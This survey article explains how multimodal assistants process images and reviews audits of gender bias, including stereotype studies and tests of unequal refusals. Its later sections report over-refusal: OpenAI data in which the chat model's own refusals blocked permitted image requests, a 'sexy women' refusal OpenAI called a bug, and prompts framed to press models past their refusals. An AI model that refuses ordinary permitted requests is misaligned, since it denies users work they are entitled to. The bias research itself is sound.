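# Gender and content bias in multimodal large language models

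## How an assistant reads a picture and what counts as gender bias

A multimodal assistant is a chat model that accepts pictures as well as text; some products also draw pictures on request. Gender bias is a systematic difference in how the assistant treats women and men. It might write "he" for a surgeon whose mask hides their face, attribute leadership to men in photographs more often than to women, or decline to draw a woman in a scene that it would draw with a man. Researchers look for such differences with audits, which give a model fixed pictures and questions and compare its answers across groups. The results matter because these models are already in use. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) mentions content moderation, image search and tools that describe scenes for their users.

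Most audits record only the final output. Reading them well takes some knowledge of which parts of the system could have produced it.

### From pixels to an answer

A typical assistant has three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, processes a single picture. The model cuts the picture, which measures 896 by 896 pixels, into 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The vision encoder, a neural network with about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The model then averages the vectors of neighboring patches, which shrinks the grid from 64 by 64 to 16 by 16 and leaves 256 vectors. Gemma 3's connector, a single multiplication by a learned matrix, converts these vectors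 to the format that the language model uses for words. The resulting "visual tokens" enter the prompt alongside the user's question.

Each visual token in this example covers a square 56 pixels wide. A face in the background may fill only one or two tokens, and the encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the scene into them. No part of the sequence represents gender separately from clothing, posture or setting.

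Designs vary between assistants. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025), the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each block of four neighboring vectors into one token. Further connectors feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that use a maximum of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per picture, depending on the setting. The 12-billion-parameter model in that family has no separate vision encoder. A single matrix converts raw patches, and the language model does all further processing. An explanation that places a bias in the vision encoder therefore cannot apply to every assistant.

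The language model then produces the answer one token at a time. Given the visual tokens $v$ and the text so far, $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it computes a probability for every possible next token,

$$p(t_{n+1} \mid v, t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The visual tokens pass through the same layers as the words.

A gendered word can therefore come from the picture itself, or the model may have learned from text and captions that "he" usually follows "surgeon". Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, showed how hard it is to tell these two sources apart from the output. They studied captioning systems, which write a one-sentence description of a photograph, and found captions with the correct gender word where the system had relied on the background rather than the person. Their baseline system chose the wrong gender in 12.8% of cases on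 a test set where about a quarter of the pictures showed women. On a set with equal numbers of women and men, the error rose to 19.3%. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that follows patterns in its training data when the picture is ambiguous.

### Where training and filters act

Developers usually train the parts in stages. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common recipe in which developers first train the connector and keep the language model fixed. Visual instruction tuning then trains the connector and the language model together on requests about pictures paired with suitable answers. This stage turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Qwen's longer schedule trains the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts together on about a trillion, and only later teaches the model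 to behave as an assistant.

Safety training also belongs to this late phase. Developers remove unsafe examples and add examples or feedback that reward declining and hedging. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind included data that encourages hedging and refusals in order to reduce factual errors, so a model's tendency to avoid guessing someone's gender need not come from data about gender. When a picture hides a worker's gender, most models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested write "the person" unless the question forces a guess. The researchers attribute this to alignment training.

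Content filters are separate programs around the model, and they matter most when the assistant generates images. Some assistants pass the request to a separate image generator, such as OpenAI's earlier system, DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The image generation that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025 is instead part of the chat model and builds the picture in sequence, much as the model builds a sentence. With a separate generator, a skew toward men can enter either when the chat model passes on the request or when the generator fills in details the request left out.

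OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three stages at which a request for a picture can fail. The chat model can decline it, classifiers can block the prompt after the chat model calls the drawing tool, and a further check can withhold the finished picture. OpenAI tested these safeguards on thousands of conversations from red teamers, people it engaged to provoke forbidden output. With the filters alone, the system fulfilled 94.1% of the requests that the rules allowed. Adding the chat model's own refusals lowered that figure to 85.6%, while the share of cases without a violation rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%. More than half of the mistaken refusals on these deliberately difficult prompts therefore came from the chat model's training. On prompts that resembled everyday use, the two setups barely differed (99.6% against 99.3%).

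Training can also teach a model to change a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking" mode that learned to turn a risky request into a safe one. On prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7% of the pictures from this mode violated policy before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. An audit that counts only refusals would score an altered picture as a success, even if the picture left out what the user asked for.

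Current products still use these layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a policy check before the image model receives the request, then a monitor that examines both the inputs and the finished picture. An outside tester often cannot tell which layer stopped a request. Google DeepMind ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 without filters, so those results apply to the model alone. Companies that build products on Gemma may add their own filters.

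### Perceived gender and three kinds of measurement

Auditors sort pictures by perceived gender, the gender that annotators or a model read from a person's appearance, because a picture does not reveal how the person identifies. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) state in *VISOGENDER* that their annotators judged gender from facial features, hair and stereotypical clothing. The annotators never spoke to the people in the pictures and made no claim about anyone's identity.

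The labels can be less reliable than that. Burns and colleagues took theirs from existing captions in a public photo collection. They counted a picture as showing a woman if at least one caption contained "woman" and none contained "man", and the reverse for men. They also noticed that caption writers name a gender even when nobody could confirm it, such as by calling a fully covered snowboarder a man, so some of the "correct" answers in such data are guesses. Nearly all of this work also uses only two gender categories. Hall and colleagues, whose own data underrepresents transgender and non-binary people, expect models to do worse for them.

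Once the groups are defined, an audit can measure representation bias, which is a skew in whom a model names, assumes or draws. Hall and colleagues test for it with 690 pictures across 23 occupations. In one task, the model is given a picture of, for example, a doctor with a patient and chooses between "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". The score is the difference in accuracy between doctors who look masculine and doctors who look feminine. In the other task, the model ranks pictures for the neutral phrase "the doctor and their patient", and the score reflects who appears near the top. The models mostly ranked masculine-looking professionals higher, but the size and even the direction of the bias varied with the task and the model.

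Content bias concerns subject matter, and audits measure it in two ways. Some compare the traits, skills and words that a model attaches to women and men, such as how often it calls each group "arrogant" or credits them with the ability to work under pressure. Others compare what kinds of content a model will produce. They usually measure the acceptance rate, the share of requests of one kind that the model fulfills rather than refuses or fails to complete.

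Results on one of these measures poorly predict results on the others. A model can recognize women and men equally well but describe them differently. A product can also describe them in the same terms but block more pictures of women, because a separate filter does the blocking.

### An audit as four choices

Every audit requires choosing pictures, questions, a measure and a comparison. Suppose an auditor collects 500 photographs of men and 500 of women and asks a model about each, "Does this person work well under pressure?" The model answers "yes" for 310 of the men (62%) and 250 of the women (50%). The yes-gap is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women, here 12 percentage points.

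Another 1,000 photographs from the same sources would give a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much it would typically vary:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{500} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

That is about 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 6 to 18 points. Zero lies well outside, and chance in the selection of photographs is an unlikely explanation. With 50 pictures of each gender and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 9.9 points and the interval would run from −7 to 31, which is compatible with no gap at all. (The formula assumes two independent sets. For matched pairs of pictures the auditor should work from the difference within each pair.)

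The interval accounts only for sampling error. If more of the men wear suits, the suits may have produced the 12-point gap. A feature that varies with gender like this is a confounder, and a larger sample of the same kind would only make the misleading gap look more certain. A different wording of the question might also give a different gap. An auditor who asks 80 questions of a model with no true gaps should still expect about four intervals to exclude zero by chance.

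The choice of measure alone can change the size of the result. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% for every man and 49% for every woman, and "no" the remainder. If the model always outputs the likelier word, the gap between men and women in "yes" answers is 100 percentage points, but the difference in average probability is 2 points. Users would see the 100-point gap, while the 2-point difference shows how small a shift in probability would change the answer. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), an audit of 22 open models, uses average probabilities, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface generally do not disclose.

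Equal treatment is the natural standard of comparison when the picture holds no evidence either way, as with working under pressure. The standard is harder to choose for occupations. Women make up about 87% of nurses in the United States, according to the labor statistics that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite. A model that drew women for 75% of nurses would overrepresent them relative to an even split but underrepresent them relative to the workforce. An auditor has to say which standard applies, and that choice can't be made from the data alone.

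### Before chat assistants

Early work measured bias by comparing a system's predictions with its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied systems that recognize activities and objects in photographs. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but 16% in the trained system's predictions, and the average skew across all activities grew by 5 percentage points. They called this growth bias amplification. A year later, Burns and colleagues studied the problem in image captioning. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, argued for measuring bias in the whole caption rather than only the gender word, and found that some systems built to reduce bias had amplified it by this measure. By then researchers were also studying image-text matching models, which score how well a phrase fits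 a picture. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews a search test by Wang and colleagues in which about 6.4 of every 10 pictures CLIP returned for gender-neutral queries showed men. CLIP's developers reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that labels such as "executive" appeared only for men when a label needed a score of 4%, but for both genders when the cutoff was 0.5%. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) also found that the biases changed with the set of available labels. Some chat assistants, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, use vision encoders from the SigLIP family, which also learned by matching pictures to text. Associations between appearance and words can therefore be present in the visual tokens before the language model writes anything.

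## The case that assistants repeat gender stereotypes

People who hold this view point out that multimodal assistants learn from pictures and text made by people, which link some jobs, skills and traits to women and others to men. Most photographs hold no evidence about whether a stranger can lead a team. If a model still answers "yes" more readily for men, something else must be driving the answer, and the associations in the training data are the obvious candidate. The case is stronger when models from different developers show the same gaps and those gaps match familiar stereotypes.

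People who think assistants repeat gender stereotypes worry more about a slight bias that recurs across a very large number of answers than about outright insults. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* warns that such models can reinforce stereotypes and existing discrimination, and that the consequences can be serious in the workplace. This audit is also the main evidence for the view.

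### Eighty-one questions about strangers

The researchers tested 22 open models with about 1 to 34 billion parameters, the learned numbers that define a network. They used 5,000 photographs of adults, half of women and half of men by perceived gender. To exclude photographs with clues about a person's job, they first asked a separate model, InternVL2-40B, whether it could recognize a particular job in each of about 205,000 candidate photographs. They discarded any for which the probability of "yes" exceeded 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4V agreed with InternVL2-40B's judgments on about 90% of a sample of 5,971 photographs. This filtering mattered because photographs of men were more likely to contain job cues in several of the source collections. It did not remove differences in clothing or expression.

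The questions covered 20 personality traits (ten positive and ten negative), 21 skills and 40 occupations. The skills came from phrases that follow "ability to" in a collection of résumés. A typical question was "Can this person work independently?", with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as lettered options. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options to make 648 versions of each group of questions, so the results did not depend on a single phrasing.

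For each picture $x$ and question $q$, they recorded the probability that the model would choose "yes", and then compared the averages for men and women:

$$\Delta_q = \text{mean}_{\text{men}}\, p(\text{yes} \mid x, q) - \text{mean}_{\text{women}}\, p(\text{yes} \mid x, q).$$

This is the yes-gap measured in probabilities instead of final answers. The researchers counted a gap as bias if a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p < 0.001. With 1,782 tests, one for each combination of model and item, chance alone would produce about two false alarms at that threshold. A model's score for traits, skills or occupations is the share of items in that category that counted as biased.

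These items had the largest gaps, averaged over the models:

| | More "yes" for men | More "yes" for women |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | irritable, stubborn, arrogant, moody, humble | friendly, creative, enthusiastic, generous, passionate |
| Skills | lead, work under pressure | communicate effectively, maintain consistency, multitask, effectively plan, follow protocols |
| Occupations | construction worker, laborer, carpenter, mechanic, chief | hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary, receptionist |

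The evidence on occupations supports this view best. Women hold 4.5% of construction laborer jobs in the United States and 3.1% of carpenter jobs, but about 92% of hairdresser and secretary jobs. Across all 40 occupations, the models in the InternVL2 and Bunny series ranked the jobs in much the same order as the labor statistics, with correlations above 0.7, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was weaker but still positive in the LLaVA-1.5 series.

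The researchers call "cleaner" the clearest exception, since the models linked it to men although 88% of US cleaners are women. This may be an artifact of how they matched job names to official categories by hand. They paired "cleaner" with "maids and housekeeping cleaners", but the exception would disappear if they had used the neighboring category of "janitors and building cleaners", which is 39% female.

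The skills fit gender stereotypes only in part. "Lead" and "work under pressure" are stereotypically male, but the models credited women with more skills overall. Only models in the Bunny series linked more of the skills to men. Psychologists often divide workplace stereotypes into agency (taking charge, achieving) for men and communality (caring, cooperating) for women. The models departed from this division by favoring women for planning and multitasking, which the researchers class as agentic, and by not favoring men for working independently.

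The results for traits do not fit the expectation that assistants disparage women. Eight of the ten traits that the models linked most to men were negative; the exceptions were "humble" and "wise". The researchers suspected that their choice of adjectives might explain this, so they repeated the test with 24 words that English texts use far more often about one gender. The four that the models linked most to men were "sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful", all of which writers use more often about women. "Hysterical" did not lean consistently either way. The models' associations were therefore strongly gendered, but they did not simply copy how people write. It would be more accurate to say that assistants have learned gendered associations, many of which match known stereotypes.

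### Size, abstention and age

A statistically significant gap can be small. If a model's "yes" probabilities typically vary by 10 percentage points from picture to picture, a gap of about 2 points would pass the test with the 500 women and 500 men from each source collection. With all 5,000 pictures, 0.9 points would be enough. A model with 30 tiny gaps would also rank as more biased than a model with five enormous ones. The scores are therefore better at showing how widespread the differences are than how much a user would notice them.

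Two further results weaken this objection but don't remove it. The researchers also plotted the average gaps and used them to identify the items in the table. When they counted only which answer was most likely, the order of the traits barely changed and nine of the ten leading occupations stayed in the top ten, so the tilt does reach the final answers. The skill results changed most, and they were the least stable in other ways too. Within the LLaVA-1.5 series alone, the share of skills with a significant gap ranged from 10% in one model to 95% in another, so I would not draw conclusions about a particular assistant from the skill results.

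The models could answer "unsure", the best choice when a photograph holds no evidence, but 12 of the 22 did so in fewer than 15% of cases. The researchers treat this habit of giving definite answers without grounds as another kind of bias. Larger models chose "unsure" more often, up to 57% of the time for InternVL2-26B. That model still had significant gaps for more than 80% of occupations, because the measure includes shifts in the probability of "yes" even when "unsure" is the most likely answer.

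All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so trends among them may not hold for newer models. Most are also far smaller than commercial assistants, which this method could not test. The more capable models tended to have more occupational gaps, which surprised the researchers, but these models also abstained more often. The underlying language model also seemed to matter, since LLaVA-1.6 models built on Vicuna had far fewer occupational gaps than those built on other language models. Further training can also shrink the gaps, but it somewhat reduces general performance.

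### The words models choose for themselves

A model might agree that a man looks arrogant when a multiple-choice question supplies the word, but never use it unprompted. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, therefore let models write freely. They used 171,000 generated pictures of people at work, grouped in matched sets where the scene stays nearly constant while the person's perceived race, gender or physical characteristics change. Five open models described the people, invented backstories for them and listed keywords for their personalities. Together with additional tests, this produced more than 57 million responses.

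To find the words that set a group apart, the researchers compared how often each word $w$ appeared in text about that group, $D$, and in text about all other groups, $O$:

$$s(w) = \log_2 \frac{\text{count}(w, D) \,/\, \text{total words}(D)}{\text{count}(w, O) \,/\, \text{total words}(O)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the word was twice as frequent for the group. The researchers kept words that scored at least 1 and had GPT-4 mark the ones that refer to stereotypes. On a sample of 300 words, human annotators agreed with 82% of GPT-4's marks. But GPT-4 found only 29% of the words that the annotators considered stereotypical or offensive, so the resulting lists probably understate the problem.

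The lists include "sassy", "bossy" and "curvy" for Black women, and "rapper", "basketball" and "jail" for Black men. One model, BakLLaVA, used "submissive" and "obedient" disproportionately for Asian women, while several used "nerdy" for Asian men. Lists for Latina women contain "seductive" and "maid". Comparing all women with all men would hide much of this, because stereotypes of women of different races can be nearly opposite. An automatic classifier also rated text about women as more flirtatious overall, especially text about young, thin or tattooed women, and this held even for pictures of dentists and cashiers.

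These words are much more common for one group than for others, but they can still be rare, since a word had to appear only ten times to qualify. Howard and colleagues report that most descriptions were neutral about race and gender. Although the same models used different words for women and men, they showed little gender bias when they rated a worker's job performance from 1 to 10. They gave clearly lower ratings to obese people of both genders.

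An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024), gives stronger evidence of unequal judgments about ability. It counted words related to competence in keywords from LLaVA-7b. White men, one of twelve groups, appeared in 8% of the pictures but received the most competence words in 29% of the matched sets. White male doctors received nearly twice as many as White female doctors. Men also received more than women among Asian and Indian subjects, but women received more among Black, Latino and Middle Eastern subjects, so the results are hard to describe as a single bias against women.

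The prompt's wording also makes the result harder to interpret. In the later version, the prompt of the same name asks how Americans perceive groups and tells the model to set aside its own beliefs. If the earlier test used the same introduction, LLaVA-7b may have been describing other people's prejudice, as instructed.

The later version also gives some evidence of where the differences come from. The researchers gave the underlying language models a written description in place of each picture and measured how much the toxicity of the answers varied between groups. The occupations and groups of pictures that produced large differences in an assistant tended to produce them in its language model too, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.77, which supports the claim that assistants inherit associations from text. But race and body size drove much of the variation in toxicity, so the result is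 weaker evidence about gender.

GPT-4o produced fewer stereotyped words than the open models, but the sample of its responses was much smaller. A GPT-4o model also filtered those responses, and it may have the same blind spots.

### Harps, drums and three genders

Pictures of people always contain more than gender, so a test with no person in the picture measures representation bias more directly. In *Symphony of Bias*, Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2026) told ten models that someone was playing an instrument and asked about the player's gender. They presented the instrument as a word, a picture without people or a recording. Each model rated three candidates (a man, a woman and a non-binary person) on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high".

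The researchers took the stereotypes from earlier social science and a survey of 47 people. To calculate an alignment score, they divided each candidate's rating by the sum of all three ratings, then subtracted the other binary gender's share from the stereotypical gender's share. If a model rates a female harpist "medium" (3) and the other two candidates "low" (2), the score is 3/7 − 2/7, or about 0.14. The harp was the most stereotyped instrument, with an average score of 0.146, which is a bias of roughly one step on the rating scale. The average for drums was 0.072, or about half a step.

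Farsi and colleagues report that about 92% of the combinations of model and instrument matched the stereotype. Their published scores suggest that this figure reflects only the text results. When the models read the instrument's name, 16 of 220 scores were negative, which leaves 93% at or above zero. Negative scores were more common among the three models that received pictures (14 of 66) and the two that received sound (17 of 42). The 92% figure also counts very small positive scores as matches, including those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers tested only on text. That model rated the three candidates almost equally and never scored above 0.006.

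The researchers conclude that stereotypes are strongest with text, weaker with pictures and weakest with sound. Averages of their scores over the instruments give a less tidy order:

| Model | Instrument named in text | Instrument shown or played |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (picture) | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (picture) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3.5 (picture) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Music Flamingo (sound) | 0.13 | 0.05 |
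| Qwen2-Audio (sound) | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The models' answers matched the stereotype more consistently with text, but in two of the three picture models the average gap was slightly larger with a picture. The result for sound depends heavily on one model. Qwen2-Audio identified fewer than 10% of the instruments from their recordings, and a model that does not recognize a harp cannot apply a stereotype about harpists. Music Flamingo identified 71% and still showed a much smaller gap with sound than with text.

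The non-binary ratings followed no consistent pattern across instruments. Models that received pictures systematically rated the non-binary candidate below one third, the share that equal treatment would give. The open models tended to rate the non-binary candidate lowest, while the closed ones placed this candidate between the man and the woman in about 60% of cases. The small share of non-binary people in the population does not justify the low ratings, because the prompt specified one person of each gender. The researchers suggest that training pictures rarely identify anyone as non-binary. They left this category out of the alignment score because earlier research has not established a stereotype to compare it with. The evidence therefore shows that some models rate non-binary musicians as less likely players in general, but not that the models repeat a specific stereotype about them.

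### Labor statistics as a yardstick

The match between occupational gaps and the US workforce is the most disputed part of this case. Some see it as proof of bias because the model judges an individual by gender, while others think the model has learned a fact about the world. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) distinguishes a descriptive standard, which compares a model with the workforce as it is, from a normative standard, which compares it with an ideal. The paper uses official statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, so even the descriptive standard requires a choice of country.

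*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of personas that language models generated for 41 occupations, uses US labor statistics as a benchmark but rejects them as a measure of fairness. The statistics reflect past inequities, so a model that matches them may still be unfair. A departure from them is not necessarily harmful either.

The defense from accuracy is strongest when a model must guess the gender of an unseen worker. If 87% of nurses are women, "she" will usually be correct. In the 22-model audit, however, models judged whether an occupation would suit a person whose perceived gender was visible. The share of nurses who are women does not answer that question. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 4% of the women and 0.6% of the men are nurses. About 87% of nurses would be women, but "no" would still be the better guess as to whether a random woman is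 a nurse, and neither percentage would show whether she had the skills for the job. Labor statistics could justify a small difference in probability between women and men, but not a confident "yes" for either.

The correlations in the audit cannot show whether the size of the differences was justified, because they compare only the order of the occupations. A model with gaps of 1 point for carpenters and half a point for farmers could have the same correlation as a model with gaps of 60 and 30 points.

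Research on text models also gives reason to doubt that models simply learn the facts. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) compared the occupations that models chose for "he" and "she" with labor statistics and with people's beliefs about the jobs, and found that the choices followed the beliefs more closely. Where a popular belief exaggerates a real imbalance, such a model would repeat the exaggeration.

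More recent results are mixed. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reviews work in which modern language models amplified gender associations well beyond US figures when resolving ambiguous pronouns. It also cites an audit in which commercial models consistently favored women when ranking résumés, possibly because later training had overcompensated. The same assistant could therefore exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance in one task and favor women in another.

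## The case that safety rules restrict content about women more

An assistant can also treat women and men differently through what it refuses to produce. Proponents of this view send a model the same request about a man and about a woman, and find that it refuses the one about the woman more often. They argue that rules meant to prevent abuse end up treating women's bodies as dangerous in themselves. This hurts people with ordinary reasons to ask, such as an illustrator who needs a reference picture or a novelist writing a love scene. The skew is also easy to overlook, because a refusal leaves no offensive output to criticize.

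The concern that safety rules restrict content about women more predates chat assistants. Balestri (2024), in *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, cites earlier research on social media platforms, which often moderated posts about women's health and bodies, including legitimate discussion, in the name of protecting the community. His own experiments, the main evidence for this view, found a very large gap between restrictions on content about women and about men.

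### Thirty tries at each request

Balestri tested ChatGPT-4o in June 2024. He asked for instructions on sexual acts, violence and drugs, and framed every request to press the model to comply. He sent each request 30 times, in a new session each time, and counted how often the model gave a relevant answer. Five harmless requests, including one about making pasta, succeeded every time.

On average, the model accepted 37% of the sexual requests and 68% of those about violence or drugs. Four of the requests specified a man and four specified a woman, in otherwise parallel wording. The model accepted 56% of attempts at the requests about men and 7% of attempts at those about women.

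In January 2025 he put the same requests to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, reports that this model accepted more of nearly everything: 54% of sexual requests and 72% of those about violence or drugs. The gender gap was smaller but still wide. These are the acceptance rates for the four pairs:

| Subject of the request | ChatGPT-4o, man | ChatGPT-4o, woman | Gemini 2.0, man | Gemini 2.0, woman |
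|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sexual contact | 87% | 7% | 60% | 57% |
| Oral sex | 33% | 20% | 93% | 23% |
| Intercourse | 23% | 0% | 27% | 7% |
| Killing | 80% | 0% | 93% | 47% |
| Average | 56% | 7% | 68% | 33% |

All eight comparisons lean the same way, which is the strongest support for the claim. But the averages hide changes in opposite directions. Between the two models, the gap for mild sexual contact fell from 80 percentage points to 3, while the gap for oral sex grew from 13 to 70, so it is hard to describe the change as one bias shrinking. The wording of the frame also changed somewhat between the studies, which may account for part of the difference.

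Accepting a request also doesn't always mean producing explicit content. In one published example, Gemini responded to an explicit request about sex with a man by giving advice about trust, communication and respecting a partner's boundaries. Balestri reasonably counted this as an acceptance because the model engaged with the subject. The measure therefore shows which topics a model will discuss, but little about how explicit its responses are. Balestri judged all the Gemini responses himself and notes that future work should use several independent raters.

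### Odds and rates

Balestri writes that ChatGPT-4o accepted male-specific requests "17.7 times more frequently" than female-specific ones. The number is correct, but it is an odds ratio, and the sentence describes a rate ratio. Each group had 120 tries. The model accepted 67 of the tries about men and did not fulfill the other 53. For women it accepted 8 and did not fulfill 112. The odds compare successes with failures, while the rate compares successes with all tries:

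$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{67/53}{8/112} \approx 17.7, \qquad \text{rate ratio} = \frac{67/120}{8/120} \approx 8.4.$$

The two ratios are nearly equal when both rates are low, but they differ more as either rate rises. The 56% acceptance rate for requests about men is high enough to double the apparent effect. The model accepted these requests about 8.4 times as often as requests about women. In the same data, it refused requests about women 2.1 times as often as requests about men (93% against 44%). The comparison of themes needs the same correction. Balestri says that violent and drug-related requests were 3.5 times more likely to succeed than sexual ones, but the ratio of the two rates is about 1.8.

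For Gemini, the rate ratio between men and women is about 2. The difference in percentage points (49 for ChatGPT-4o and 35 for Gemini) is probably the easiest figure to interpret, because it is the same size whether one counts successes or failures.

### Four requests are not 120 cases

The larger problem is how much evidence these averages provide. Balestri's significance tests treat every try as a separate observation. On that basis, a 95% interval for ChatGPT-4o's gap would run from about 39 to 59 points, too far from zero for chance to be a plausible explanation.

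But 30 tries at one request mostly measure how the model responds to that wording. If it refuses all 30 times, the true acceptance rate for that wording is probably below 10%. The tries don't show what would happen with a different verb or scenario. For a general claim about "content about women", the relevant sample is the four pairs, with gaps of 80, 13, 23 and 80 points. A standard confidence interval for the average gap runs from −8 to 106 points. The upper end is impossible, since a gap cannot exceed 100 points, which suggests that four pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. A model with no overall tendency, whose gaps fell in either direction at random, would still lean the same way in all four pairs one time in eight.

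For killing and for mild sexual contact, ChatGPT-4o's behavior in June 2024 still clearly depended on whether the request said "man" or "woman". But it is uncertain how far the pattern extends beyond the sentences Balestri chose. The comparison of themes also depends on the choice of sentences. Gemini refused one of the two drug requests every time and accepted the other in 28 of 30 tries. Without the request it always refused, its average acceptance rate for violence and drugs would be 84% instead of 72%.

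Balestri also asked ChatGPT-4o about killing a white, a Black, an Asian and a Native American person, and it refused every time. The request succeeded in 90% of tries when it named no group and in 80% when it was about a man. The model may have learned to refuse violence against any named group without treating "man" as one. Men and women would still be treated unequally, but for reasons that had little to do with ideas about women in particular. The refusals for a white person fit this explanation better than the idea that the model protected only disadvantaged groups.

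### A larger test of text requests

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) avoided the problem of too few requests by filling each of 800 templates for hateful or demeaning text with 41 different groups. They gave the resulting requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Five of the groups concerned gender: men, women, transgender men, transgender women and non-binary people.

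Every model complied most often when the target was men or women. All the models except GPT-4o complied least often when the target was transgender men and women. For GPT-4o, the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.087). With 800 requests per group, a gap close to Balestri's 49 points would have been obvious.

The two findings about GPT-4o may be compatible. Khorramrouz and Levy asked for insults and stereotypes about whole groups, whereas Balestri asked for sexual or violent acts involving one person. A model may well be more cautious about the second kind of request when the person is a woman. There are faint signs of such caution in the larger study too. When that study combined gender with a nationality or religion that models seldom refused, the refusal rate for men followed the lower of the two rates, and the refusal rate for women followed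 the higher one. Still, the larger study makes it difficult to claim that GPT-4o restricted content about women more in general.

### Pictures: a bug, a word and a filter

The first Balestri study included an experiment with pictures. Balestri asked ChatGPT-4o to draw a nuclear disaster and then requested additions, with up to ten attempts at each. Dead people and a child appeared on the first attempt, blood on the third and more corpses on the fourth. The model refused or failed at all five requests for nudity, which ranged from naked people to a half-naked man or woman and a man with a visible nipple.

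This supports the claim that the product tolerated gore far better than nudity. It doesn't support the claim about gender, because the requests failed for both sexes, and a test in which every request fails can't reveal a gender gap. A disaster scene is also an odd setting for testing ordinary nudity. Balestri's evidence for a gender gap therefore comes entirely from text.

Evidence about gender in image tools is more scattered. In March 2025, as OpenAI was rolling out image generation in GPT-4o, a user on X posted that ChatGPT would draw "sexy men" but not "sexy women". According to NDTV, ChatGPT cited its policy when it declined. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was a bug, that the request should be allowed and that the company would fix it.

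One screenshot can't show how often this happens, especially since image tools often accept a request on one try and refuse it on another. Altman's reply is more informative, because he treated the difference as real and said OpenAI's rules permitted both pictures. If so, the difference must have come from how training or filters applied those rules, and someone who audited only the written policy would have missed it.

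For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists free access to GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 for five weeks and logged 2,092 image requests, of which the system rejected 401. One participant noticed much more "pushback" whenever she tried to include women in a scene. Another wanted a sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau, whose sphinxes have bare breasts. Her request named Oedipus and the sphinx but no woman, and it failed twice before the same wording worked. She guessed that the system was checking the finished image, which is consistent with OpenAI's published description of its layered safeguards.

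The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted rejection from the words in each request. "Female" was among the 40 words most strongly linked to rejection, and "male" was among the 40 most strongly linked to acceptance. This agrees with what the artists said, but it is weak independent evidence. The model used 2,088 words as predictors but was fitted to only 2,092 requests, many of them repeats, and one person made a third of the attempts. "Banana", "robot" and "two" are also on the rejection list, presumably because they occurred in requests that failed for other reasons. "Female" may be there for the same reason, because it occurred in attempts at nudes. Taylor and colleagues say that the analysis is not a comprehensive audit.

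### Do nudity detectors flag women more?

A detector that screens finished pictures could plausibly cause unequal refusals, because it can react to a woman's body even when the request never mentions one. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a 2023 *Guardian* investigation by the journalists Mauro and Schellmann for the finding that such detectors tend to label more pictures of women than of men as sexually suggestive. The paper also ran a nudity detector over pictures from an image generator. It concedes that if more pictures of women set off the detector, the count alone does not show whether the generator drew women with fewer clothes or the detector is stricter with women.

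In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) measured mistakes more directly. They ran three publicly available detectors on 3,173 nudes from the art site WikiArt. They regarded all the art as acceptable, so they counted every picture a detector marked as unsafe as a false alarm. They also tested the detectors on about 3,000 pornographic pictures to see how strict each was.

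| Detector | False alarms, art showing women | False alarms, art showing men | Pornography caught |
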